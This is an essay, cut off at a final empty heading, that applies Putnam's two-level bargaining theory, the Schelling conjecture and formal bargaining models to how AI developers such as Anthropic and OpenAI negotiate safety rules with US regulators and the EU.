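# How domestic and international pressures shape AI developers' safety policies and their bargaining with regulators

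## Two-level bargaining and the parties to AI safety rules

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own safety rules and bargain with governments over regulation. Negotiators on either side can rarely agree to terms on their own. A chief executive needs the support of a board, investors, staff and customers. An official needs the support of legislators, voters and industry, and sometimes must also deal with a foreign government. This is two-level bargaining, in which each negotiator must also win the consent of a group on their own side. The political scientist Robert Putnam set out the theory in 1988 to explain diplomacy between states, and most of it also applies to talks between a company and a regulator.

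Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew opposing criticisms in October 2026 over a draft federal law on AI safety. Its staff had been showing the draft to congressional offices, and Politico obtained the text. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also override (preempt) some state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate as long as there was no strong federal law. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, said the draft protected the public too little. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, objected that it set the threshold for frontier systems so low that it would cover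 much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Both complaints appear in the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

Anthropic could also have faced pressure from its own staff. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted them to look into the draft and ask questions. Within two days, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the preemption wording. His statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not restrain regulation at either state or federal level. Safety advocates were likely to reject wording that satisfied those members.

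### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) opens with a summit that went unexpectedly well. Western economies were still recovering from the first oil shock. The Carter administration and the weaker economies wanted Germany and Japan to spend more to help other countries recover. The Germans and Japanese replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, led complaints about how much oil America imported. Jimmy Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

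Seven leaders met in Bonn on 16 and 17 July 1978 and exchanged economic commitments. In the declaration of the G7 (1978), Germany promised to propose extra measures worth up to 1 per cent of national product to its legislature. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, committed to growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's. President Carter said that American oil prices would rise to the world level by the end of 1980. The leaders also promised to seek parliamentary and public support for these commitments. In his *Bonn Economic Summit Conference Informal Exchange With Reporters* on the first evening, Carter said he hoped Congress would act without delay.

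The US State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* show the leaders bargaining with their publics in mind. Fukuda was happy for others to quote his 7 per cent growth target, but he would not have it in the declaration, because the Japanese might feel singled out and he would face criticism at home. Carter suggested giving the increase over the previous year instead. Fukuda objected that people would add the two numbers together, but he accepted the suggestion.

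Putnam argues that each government already contained a minority that wanted what the other governments were asking for. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry favoured a stimulus, as did the trade unions, but the Finance Ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner opposed it. Schmidt posed as reluctant and, in a phrase Putnam reports, "let himself be pushed". Japan's trade ministry and business interests used American pressure against a stubborn Ministry of Finance. Carter's economic officials wanted higher oil prices, though his political aides did not, and American negotiators occasionally invited foreign counterparts to press Washington harder. None of these factions could have won alone, and foreign pressure would also have failed without domestic allies.

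The governments then kept most of their promises. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did. In April 1979 he ordered a gradual end to oil price controls, which brought American prices to the world level by October 1981, later than the date in the declaration.

Putnam concedes that it is harder to establish how much of this the summit caused. A Japanese finance official attributed 70 per cent to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed fifty-fifty. Bonn was also an unusual case to build a theory on. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Bonn Summit and the road to globalisation* quotes Putnam and his co-author Nicholas Bayne calling it a "rare and perhaps even unique" example of economic coordination, and their book *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* recounts that a more austere strategy took over after the second oil shock. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*,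 by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, later tested the theory more widely, with eleven studies on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade.

### Levels, ratification and win-sets

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II each negotiator turns to their own constituents, the people or bodies whose consent or cooperation the negotiator needs. In practice the stages overlap. Negotiators sound out their constituents before they start, and the talks can end just because they expect a rejection at home.

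Ratification is any process, formal or informal, by which constituents accept or block a deal. A Senate vote on a treaty is a formal example. Putnam gives an informal example in which a debtor country's government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Ratification fails if labour unions withhold the cooperation that the programme needs.

A side's win-set is all the deals that its constituents would ratify. Both sides have to ratify the same text, so constituents who amend it reopen the talks. They have to compare the text with the no-agreement outcome, which is what each party gets if the talks fail, rather than with the deal they would have liked. Putnam cites Congresswoman Lynn Martin, who voted for a tax bill in 1986 despite her worries about it because the alternative was no tax reform.

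A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely, but they also weaken the negotiator. A counterpart who knows that Schmidt could sell a worse deal in Germany has reason to offer him one, whereas a negotiator with a narrow win-set can truthfully say that his constituents would reject it. Putnam credits this idea to the strategist Thomas Schelling. The Schelling conjecture, which later theorists tested formally, is that a negotiator whose constituents limit concessions gets a better deal.

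### What makes a win-set large or small

The first of Putnam's three influences is the preferences and coalitions of constituents. The less constituents stand to lose without an agreement, the fewer deals they will ratify. He suggests, for example, that small-town barbers would be more isolationist than international bankers. By the same reasoning, a developer that is free to release a model has little reason to accept a testing rule, unlike one that first needs a government's permission.

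What constituents disagree about also matters. Sometimes they all want the same thing and differ only on how hard to push for it, as Americans did over the Panama Canal in the 1970s. This kind of division makes agreement harder, because the hard-liners may block any compromise. In other disputes, constituents want opposite things. In 1919, for example, some American opponents of the Versailles Treaty thought it punished the losing countries too severely, while others wanted tougher terms. In these disputes, a divided side can be easier to deal with than a united one, which Putnam shows with two possible agreements, A and B, and a simple majority rule.

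| | Share of constituents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided side | 45% | A | No agreement | B |
| | 45% | B | No agreement | A |
| | 10% | B | A | No agreement |
| United side | 90% | A | No agreement | B |
| | 10% | B | A | No agreement |

Suppose the divided side's negotiator brings home A. The 45 per cent who like A best vote for it, as do the 10 per cent who prefer either deal to none, so it passes with 55 per cent. If the negotiator brings home B, the other 45 per cent and the same 10 per cent ratify it. Both deals are in the win-set, even though B would beat A in a direct domestic vote. On the united side, A passes unanimously and B gets only 10 per cent, so the other country has to accept A or get no deal.

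The result depends on the 10 per cent who prefer either deal to none. If they preferred no agreement, A and B would each have only 45 per cent support, and the divided side could ratify neither. A split among constituents therefore does not by itself make ratification easier. Anthropic's draft was criticised from two opposite directions, and its prospects depended on how many legislators would rather have an imperfect federal law than none.

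Political institutions also affect the size of a win-set. The American constitution lets 34 of 100 senators block a treaty, which gives the United States a smaller win-set than a simple majority rule would. Japan's habit of seeking broad consensus has a similar effect. Strong party discipline widens a win-set because the leader can count on more votes. A government strong enough to ratify nearly anything, such as an entrenched dictatorship, cannot plausibly claim that domestic opinion rules out a bad deal.

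The last influence on the size of a win-set is the negotiators' strategy. Each negotiator wants the other's win-set to be as large as possible but has mixed motives about their own, because a larger one makes a deal easier to reach and a smaller one strengthens their bargaining position. A union leader can hold a strike vote to show resolve, but the vote may leave members too angry to accept a compromise. Negotiators also have a motive to understate what their constituents would accept, and outsiders struggle to tell when they are doing so. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misread one another's domestic politics. A negotiator does best by persuading the other side that the proposed deal will be ratified but that one slightly more favorable to them will not. Carter did this before the summit by sending Senator Byrd to Bonn, which convinced Schmidt that ending oil price controls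 immediately was impossible but ending them by 1981 was feasible.

Negotiators have their own opinions and can refuse a deal that their constituents would accept. Putnam's example is Woodrow Wilson, who refused to accept reservations to the Versailles Treaty. Perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate and the American public would have accepted the treaty with reservations, and Britain and France would have tolerated them.

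### Broken promises and ways to win consent

Involuntary defection is breaking a promise because constituents will not let the negotiator keep it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs duty, but Congress refused to approve the change. Involuntary defection needs a different remedy from deliberate cheating, because the prospect of future dealings may deter a cheat but does not help a negotiator who has lost the vote. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart, and a negotiator who has had a change of mind may prefer to blame the legislature.

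A side-payment is a benefit on another matter, given to win support for a deal. During the Panama Canal Treaty fight, Carter's White House offered public works projects to help win over wavering senators. Putnam measures a side-payment by how much it adds to the chance of ratification. Even a large benefit is wasted on people who would have voted yes anyway, while a small one may be enough if it moves a swing voter.

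Synergistic linkage means joining issues internationally so that a policy blocked at home gains enough support to pass. Most constituents may oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in return for more jobs in export industries. A domestic bargain cannot offer those jobs because they depend on faster growth abroad, but an international deal can, as the one at Bonn did. Nobody's preferences have to change, because the international deal creates a new option.

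Reverberation occurs when foreign pressure changes the balance of opinion inside a country or organisation. One German who came late to supporting stimulus in 1978 explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious group of central bankers, had eventually supported the idea. Foreign pressure can also backfire, which Putnam expects to happen more often when the domestic audience sees the foreigner as an adversary.

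### A worked example: days of testing

Suppose a regulator and a developer are negotiating how many days a new model must be tested before release. The regulator's legislature would rather have no rule than one requiring fewer than 30 days, and the developer's backers would rather have no deal than one requiring more than 60. Both groups would therefore accept any figure from 30 to 60. If the negotiators split the range evenly, they settle on 45.

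Now the legislature raises its minimum to 50 days. Possible deals then range from 50 to 60 days, and an even split gives 55. The regulator has gained ten days without offering anything in return, as the Schelling conjecture predicts. The legislature is encouraged and raises its minimum again, to 70. The developer's backers still accept no more than 60, so no deal is possible and both sides get the no-agreement outcome.

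If the legislature's minimum is *L* and the backers' maximum is *U*, a deal is possible whenever *L* is no greater than *U*, and an even split falls at (*L* + *U*)/2. Each extra day the legislature demands adds half a day to the final deal until *L* equals *U*. If it demands another day beyond that, no deal is possible and the gain is lost. A tighter limit from its backers helps the developer in the same way. If they had refused anything above 40 days at the start, the range would have been 30 to 40 days and the split 35.

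The even split is an assumption. Putnam's diagram, which draws the same kind of line for two unnamed parties, shows only the range of possible deals. He also stresses that negotiators seldom know the other side's limit. If the developer's backers would have tolerated 75 days but the company had claimed their limit was 60, a demand for 70 would have produced a deal at 72.5 under an even split.

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary system under which the United States government could have access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before their wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advised developers to consider whether their release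 schedules should allow for the 30 days, and said the voluntary system might become a foundation for firmer oversight.

### Constituents on the government's side and the company's

That order had been through an informal ratification of its own, without a legislative vote. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked parts of the text. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and technology executives. If the report is right, industry was acting as a constituent of the government, and the text Trump finally signed was closer to what industry would accept.

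Legislators are the most visible constituents on the government's side, because a regulator can seldom promise a new law without them. They disagree among themselves and answer to voters. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Democrats in Congress have largely resisted weakening the safeguards that California, Illinois and New York enacted, while technology groups complain about the cost of complying with different rules in different states. In October 2026, Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections.

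Putnam wrote mostly about governments, but his scheme only requires two organisations whose negotiators need approval from their own constituents, and his examples include labour and management. A company can therefore be a party at Level I. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) gives another reason to treat AI companies as parties, which is that they have begun to make geopolitical decisions that people normally expect states to make.

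Hart (2008), in *The Political Theory of the Firm*, finds that research on business and government usually treats a company as one person with one aim. He grants that this assumption has been productive, but notes that companies consist of people, including lobbyists, whose goals may differ. He cites research that followed eleven lobbyists around Washington and found that they had considerable freedom to pursue their own policy preferences, which sometimes conflicted with their employers'.

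A frontier developer must satisfy its board and investors first, since it spends money long before it earns it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, and some of that money came with conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) reports that OpenAI's board was questioning chief executive Sam Altman's strategy of committing to ever more computing power. By December, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), investors had grown more worried about the company's finances, and customers were not increasing their spending as much as it had expected. The same report puts Anthropic's public share offering at $81 billion, the largest ever, which gave Anthropic new shareholders to satisfy.

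A developer's customers include deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build its model into their own products or work. A long delay before release hurts both deployers and investors, so both groups would presumably narrow the range of testing rules that a developer can accept. The reports about OpenAI's finances do not show this happening, as they concern revenue and computing contracts, and nobody in them objects to a safety rule.

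In mid-2026 OpenAI had to deal with its financiers and the government at once. TVN24's Polish report *Bilion albo nic. OpenAI może opóźnić debiut na giełdzie* describes Altman refusing to consider a stock market valuation other than a trillion dollars. At about the same time, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Altman told employees that the company would start with a limited preview for selected partners and the government would approve access customer by customer.

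A simpler account might still explain such a case. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) models regulators and AI firms as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. If any profit-seeking company facing a powerful regulator would have done the same thing, considering its constituents adds nothing to the explanation. Putnam proposed telling the two accounts apart by looking at who benefits from concessions. Negotiators who care about Level II should aim concessions at wavering constituents on the other side, even when a different concession would be worth more to that side as a whole. It also helps to establish what the constituents wanted before the deal, because otherwise an analyst can invent a win-set to fit any outcome.

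### Where the fit is loose

Companies rarely put a safety policy to a vote. A board may have to approve one, but employees and customers usually learn of it once it exists, and then tolerate it or object. Putnam's broad definition of ratification allows for this, since the labour unions in his IMF example held no vote either. But without a vote, the win-set has no exact boundary. Ratifying a treaty takes sixty-seven votes in a full Senate, whereas a chief executive has no comparable threshold for how many engineers or customers the company can do without.

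A company's constituents can also leave much more easily than a country's citizens can. Customers cancel, investors sell, and researchers take jobs with a rival. The threat of leaving gives them influence, but they lose it once they leave, and those who remain may accept deals that the leavers would have fought. GameStar's *24 Stunden Chaos bei OpenAI*, a German report, lists senior safety staff who have left OpenAI: Jan Leike of the Superalignment team in May 2024, Miles Brundage in October 2024, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, in 2026. These departures were not necessarily all protests against company policy. Heidecke, for example, left during a reorganisation.

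Parties also sometimes act on both sides of a negotiation. Putnam noted that a mining company might advise both its home government and the government whose minerals it wanted. Anthropic will have to obey any federal law Congress passes, and in October 2026 it was also giving congressional offices a draft of one.

Finally, Putnam's negotiators represent sovereign states that cannot command each other, whereas a government that fails to reach agreement with a company may be able to legislate anyway. The company could then face a stricter rule than the one it rejected. How seriously it takes that risk depends on whether the regulator has enough votes to pass such a rule.

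## When a constraint at home helps or hurts a negotiator

The advantage that the Schelling conjecture predicts depends on two conditions. If a regulator's legislature insists on 50 days of testing, the regulator benefits only if the developer believes the legislature will refuse anything shorter and the developer's own backers will accept 50. When either condition fails, the advantage can shrink, disappear or turn into a loss.

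### Schelling's house buyer

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit does little good, because any buyer would say so. He could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

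The buyer gains by giving up some of his freedom. He would be in the same position if he were buying for a board of directors that had authorised $16,000 and could not meet again for months. Schelling's political example is an American administration negotiating within limits set by Congress, which clearly will not reconvene in time to change them. Union officials create a similar constraint when they persuade their members that management could pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less. The officials then cannot accept $1.60, even if they want to.

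Schelling also described how the tactic can fail. The seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet, so the buyer is better off if the third party is hard to reach. Someone who stakes a reputation on a demand needs an audience, which the other side can try to remove by insisting on secret talks. Both sides may also commit themselves at once. If they bargain by post, the buyer may sign a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is on its way, and then there is no sale. Later theorists usually cite the version of the essay in Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

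### Two negotiators with constituents

In most early formal models of the conjecture, only one negotiator faced a domestic constraint. Tarar (2001) modeled constraints on both in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*. The logic is easiest to follow in a simple alternating-offers game.

Two negotiators, A and B, have 100 points to divide. A proposes a split. If B accepts, the constituents must also ratify it. If B or the constituents refuse, B proposes the next split, and A and B keep alternating. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent.

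With no constituents to satisfy, A keeps about 53 points and offers B about 47. B accepts because if it waited a round to become the proposer, it would get about 53 points, which are worth only about 47 today.

Now suppose A's constituents reject anything below 60. When B's turn comes, B has to give A 60 and keeps 40. Getting 40 then is worth 36 to B a round earlier, so A can open by offering 36 and keep 64. Whoever goes first, A does better than it would without the constraint.

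If B's constituents now require at least 38, A has to raise the opening offer from 36 to 38 and keeps 62. B gains two points from the constraint, but A still gets far more than the original 53. If B's constituents had also demanded 60, no split would have satisfied both sides.

Tarar similarly concludes that when one negotiator has a high constraint and the other has a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one.

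A deal can be better for a country without being better for its negotiator. Koenig and Slapin (2004) summarise a model by Milner and Rosendorff in which a hawkish legislature helps a government that wants closer integration with other countries, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. Once the legislature's preferences are far enough from the government's, the outcome reflects what the legislature wants.

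Constraints can also rule out good deals, as Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification*. A legislature that will pass only a 50-day testing rule prevents its regulator from agreeing to a 40-day rule with fuller access to the model, which the regulator might have preferred. Humphreys criticises earlier models for assuming that constituents compare each deal only with having no agreement. In practice, a rejection often reopens the talks, so constituents may turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. When he allows for this, the need for ratification helps negotiators even if their constituents would rather have any deal than none. The exceptions are extreme cases where the negotiators are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide.

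### When the other side does not know the limit

Suppose a developer can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer of testing days. It values a deal at 60 minus the number of days, and no deal at 0. The regulator's legislature will reject any offer below a minimum, which the developer believes is 30 days with probability *p* and 50 otherwise. Only offers of 30 or 50 make sense. An offer of 40 would still fail if the minimum were 50, and would be ten days more than necessary if it were 30.

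If the developer offers 50, the legislature is certain to accept, and the deal is worth 10. If the developer offers 30, the deal is worth 30, but the legislature accepts only with probability *p*, so the offer is worth 30*p* on average. The developer therefore offers 30 whenever *p* is greater than one third.

| Probability that the minimum is 30 | Value of offering 30 | Value of offering 50 | Offer | Result if the minimum is 30 | Result if the minimum is 50 |
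|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 30 days | 30-day rule | No deal |
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 | 50 days | 50-day rule | 50-day rule |

At *p* = 0.5 the talks fail half the time, even though any figure from 50 to 60 days would have suited both sides. A regulator with the stricter legislature gets no rule, while one with the more lenient legislature gets 30 days. At *p* = 0.2, even a regulator who would have accepted 30 days gets 50. In this example the regulator gains from what the developer believes about the legislature, and for any given belief, actually having a high minimum can only hurt the regulator.

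Both sides would benefit if a regulator whose legislature requires at least 50 days could prove it. At *p* = 0.5, a developer that knew the minimum in advance would expect 20 instead of 15. But a regulator whose legislature requires only 30 days would also like to claim that the minimum is 50, so the claim alone proves nothing. Putnam suggests that a negotiator could submit a trial agreement for ratification and let the constituents reject it, though this takes time.

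If the developer could make a second offer, a legislature with a minimum of 30 might reject 30 because it expected 50 to follow, and the developer could not tell this bluff from a real limit. Tarar finds that, with incomplete information, the exact opposite of the Schelling conjecture can occur, and that in one equilibrium delay of this kind leaves both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained. But uncertainty does not always cancel the advantage of a high constraint.

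Theorists disagree about how often the conjecture holds, partly because they make different assumptions about who is uncertain. According to *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000), Milner and Rosendorff modelled actors who were unsure about others in their own country, because they wanted to explain why leaders sign deals that their legislatures then reject. In that model, the conjecture holds only under limited conditions. Clark and Duchesne instead assumed that the foreign negotiator was unsure what the home legislature would accept. This allowed the home negotiator to bluff, and the conjecture held more widely.

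Some negotiators might choose to give someone at home a veto. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, shows that this choice depends on what the foreign country knows and on how closely the veto-holder's preferences match the negotiator's.

### Promises made in public

A leader can also create a constraint by promising voters a particular result. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled such promises in 2005. A leader who would lose support by settling for less has a reason to hold out, which gives a counterpart who knows this a reason to give way. But if both leaders make promises, they can commit themselves to demands that no single agreement could meet.

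Suppose two leaders would split 100 points evenly if neither had promised anything. If only one of them promises to get 60, she gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both promise 60, they still split evenly, but each loses support worth 5 points for falling short and finishes with 45. Each leader does better by promising, whatever the other does, since 60 is more than 50 and 45 is more than 40. So both promise, and each finishes with 45 points instead of the 50 they would have had if neither had promised.

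The consequences are more serious when failure to agree means war. In the model in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, public commitments can give a side leverage even when neither side has hidden information. When both sides use commitments this way, war becomes an equilibrium outcome, which gives leaders a reason to negotiate in secret.

A public promise is useful to a negotiator only if they would suffer for breaking it. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) questions the usual assumption that leaders lose their constituents' respect when they compromise, and tests how they can avoid losing it. If they can keep that respect easily, their counterparts have less reason to take their promises seriously.

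Elections complicate this further. International agreements are rarely formally ratified, as Melnick and Smith (2022) note in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, but leaders still have to face voters. In their model, a foreign power offers a deal before an election, and the winner may try to renegotiate it afterwards. A dovish leader would accept any of three possible deals, while a hawkish one would normally refuse the least favorable. So only the hawk can credibly threaten to walk out of that deal after the election.

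A hawk's ability to negotiate better terms can work against her once she is in office. If voters think ahead, an unfavorable deal gives them a reason to re-elect her, because she is the candidate who can improve it. She may therefore accept terms she would otherwise have refused, and in extreme cases her deal is worse than a dove's. Melnick and Smith conclude that the Schelling conjecture holds for only some of the ways voters judge their leaders.

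### Evidence from trade talks between Europe and the United States

Trade talks between the European Union and the United States are a useful test because the two economies were close in size. Clark and colleagues put 1997 output at about $8.1 trillion for the EU and $7.8 trillion for the US. They argue that when neither side is much stronger economically, political institutions are more likely to explain who gets the better deal. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, but the member states had to approve the result, and at times a single state could block it.

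Their main case is the farm negotiations in the Uruguay Round, the global trade talks that began in 1986. The Americans proposed eliminating all farm subsidies by 2000. France led the member states that wanted to keep export subsidies, and the Europeans could agree only on a position the Americans would not accept. Attempts to finish the round failed in December 1990 and December 1991. In May 1992 the EU reformed its own farm policy, which gave the Commission more room to negotiate. That November the two sides reached the Blair House agreement, which included a 21 per cent cut in the volume of subsidised exports.

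France denounced the Blair House agreement. French farmers protested, and the agreement became a central issue in the March 1993 election, which brought a centre-right coalition to power. In September the member states decided to monitor the European Commission constantly and informally agreed to approve the final result by consensus. Congress had promised to vote on a trade deal without amending it, but this "fast-track" authority was due to expire on 15 December. The Americans reopened the agreement and accepted weaker terms rather than risk a breakdown.

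This is stronger evidence than a single successful negotiation, because the ratification rules changed while the trade relationship stayed much the same. Tight national control prevented a deal, looser control made one possible, and renewed French influence then moved the terms in Europe's favour. But other things changed too. The election and the protests made it harder for France to make concessions, and the deadline put pressure on Washington. It is also unclear whether Europe as a whole gained, since Clark and colleagues say most member states had benefited from the original agreement.

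Duchesne statistically analyzed 75 disputes between 1975 and 1993 in which the United States invoked Section 301, a law for retaliating against unfair trade practices. American negotiators did worse against opponents with more institutional constraints. They did much better against Japan, where a majority government faced no institutional veto, than against the EU.

Economic exposure could explain some of this difference. Relative to the size of their economies, an interruption in trade would have hurt the United States and the EU about equally, while Japan was about four times as exposed as the United States. Clark and colleagues accept that the EU's roughly equal exposure may account for part of its success. The sample is also unusual. The researchers believe that many disputes ended before reaching the formal stage and that those that reached it had uncertain outcomes.

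Meunier (2000), in *What Single Voice?*, distinguishes between "conservative" and "reformist" negotiations. In *The EU with a single voice* (1997), she argued that whether the EU's institutions help or hurt it in negotiations depends on whether the context is defensive or offensive. In the farm talks, the EU was defending subsidies that would continue if the talks failed, so France could credibly threaten to block a deal. A veto is probably less useful to a side that wants to change the existing rules, because failure leaves those rules in place. A regulator asking for a new testing requirement is often in this position.

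The EU may also have gained leverage just by negotiating as one large market, which Meunier describes as a central reason for trade integration. It would have had this leverage under any voting rule. Her later book, which opens with *A Single European Voice in Trade*, covers four negotiations between the 1960s and 2003. All four involve the same two parties, so we can't tell from them whether constraints would also help a much weaker party.

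### Objections to the theory

A two-level explanation is circular if the only evidence for the constituents' limit is the deal itself. Putnam similarly complained that theories of "state strength" risked measuring a state's strength by the success they were meant to explain.

Researchers can solve this by estimating the limit from other evidence, as Hug and Koenig (2002) did for the EU's Amsterdam Treaty. For each of fifteen countries, they combined the ratification rules with the preferences of the people and bodies that had to ratify the treaty. Their model explained the final treaty better when it included these constraints, and its results suggest that the constraints led governments to remove issues from the negotiations.

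Another objection is that negotiators have aims of their own. Putnam starts by assuming that they only represent their constituents, but later drops that assumption. A leader may want to become more popular, to pass a policy that has stalled at home, or to do what they think is right for the country. In 1974 and 1977, Italian conservatives used pressure from the IMF to make policy changes they could not otherwise have achieved. The economist Luigi Spaventa argued that the unions and Communists also favoured austerity, and found the IMF's demands helpful in dealing with their own members. A chief executive who blames the board for refusing a testing rule may likewise agree with the board.

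The theory can allow for this by giving the negotiator a limit too. Clark and colleagues explain that the tighter of the two limits then determines the range of possible deals. If a board would accept up to 60 days of testing but the chief executive would accept no more than 40, the board's limit has no effect. But an analyst must then estimate both limits, and the negotiator has reasons to misreport both.

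Groups can also form alliances across borders without going through their governments. Putnam admits that leaving these alliances out of his account is a considerable simplification, especially when governments negotiate often and the public pays little attention. For example, representatives of farmers in different European countries dealt directly with one another.

Some of this activity fits the theory. In 1977 the IMF's negotiator tried to enlarge the Italian win-set by consulting Italian unions and left-wing leaders, then changing the proposal to emphasise long-term investment while keeping the short-term demands. The theory fits less well when private groups settle a matter among themselves, because the two governments' negotiators are then no longer the only link between the two sides.

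### What to look for before a deal

The best evidence of whether constituents mattered comes from before the agreement, such as a legislature's vote on a minimum, conditions investors attached to their money, or a board resolution. A two-level explanation is more convincing if the constituents' limit then changes and the terms change with it, while the regulator's powers and the developer's market position stay the same. It is less convincing if the limit loosens but the negotiator's position doesn't change, or if developers with very different constituents all accept the same terms. The regulator's power may then be enough to explain the outcome.

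The order of events also matters, though it can be hard to interpret. If constituents objected before the negotiator took a position, their objections may have constrained that position. If they objected only after the negotiator encouraged them to, the constraint may still be real, as with Schelling's union officials, but the negotiator helped create it.

Concessions and threats aimed at undecided constituents would also support the theory. Putnam cites John Conybeare's research on the trade wars between England and the Hanseatic League, a group of northern European trading towns. Retaliation failed to deter the other side, Conybeare argued, because it had not hit the crucial members of the opposing coalition. Putnam also cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing. Leaders were divided in half the cases, and knowing about the internal bargaining made the outcomes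 considerably easier to predict.

Snyder and Diesing also found that governments rarely tried to assess each other's internal politics, and did it badly when they did. An analyst therefore needs to know both what the constituents wanted and what the other side believed at the time. If a developer had never heard of a legislature's 50-day minimum, the minimum cannot have led it to offer more days, although it could still have caused the talks to fail.

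## How the European Union negotiated its rules for general-purpose models, 2023–2025

Passing a European Union law requires a third level of consent beyond Putnam's two. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 member states, each adopt a position. Their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and both institutions must approve the result. A national government first needs the support of its own ministries, coalition parties and industries, then has to agree with other governments on what the Council will accept. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency then has to reach a deal with Parliament. A company that persuades one large government can delay a law for the whole EU.

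### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, points out that the proposal did not deal precisely with foundation models, the large models such as GPT-4 that companies build into many products. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023. Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that train these models, while the Council preferred to start with lighter rules that the Commission could tighten later.

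Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, proposed a compromise with stricter rules for the most capable models. On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) calls this a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of them, put the law's chances then at "maybe 0% or 10%" in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

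The three governments wanted a code of conduct instead. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* describes a plan under which developers would have published data sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies, and faced sanctions only after repeated breaches. The law would have regulated applications but not the underlying models. In an example from Fortune (2023), it would have covered OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4.

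Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany stood to gain from this. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, documented their access to ministers. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobby papers, the company argued for regulating applications but not models, which became Germany's position. Mistral was months old and had 22 employees, but its representatives dined with President Macron at the Élysée Palace. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation of AI when he was France's digital minister.

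The match between Aleph Alpha's papers and German policy is good evidence that the company shaped the government's position. But ministers also had their own reasons to listen, and may not have needed much persuading if they were looking for a national champion. In an internal memo from April 2023, economy ministry officials were already recommending that the ministry make itself "visible" in AI.

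It is also unclear how purely French Mistral's interests were. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with the company and a €15 million investment. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and people involved in the negotiations had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end. This may have been coordinated, or the American companies may have seen that Mistral was already asking for what they wanted.

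### What the December 2023 compromise gave each side

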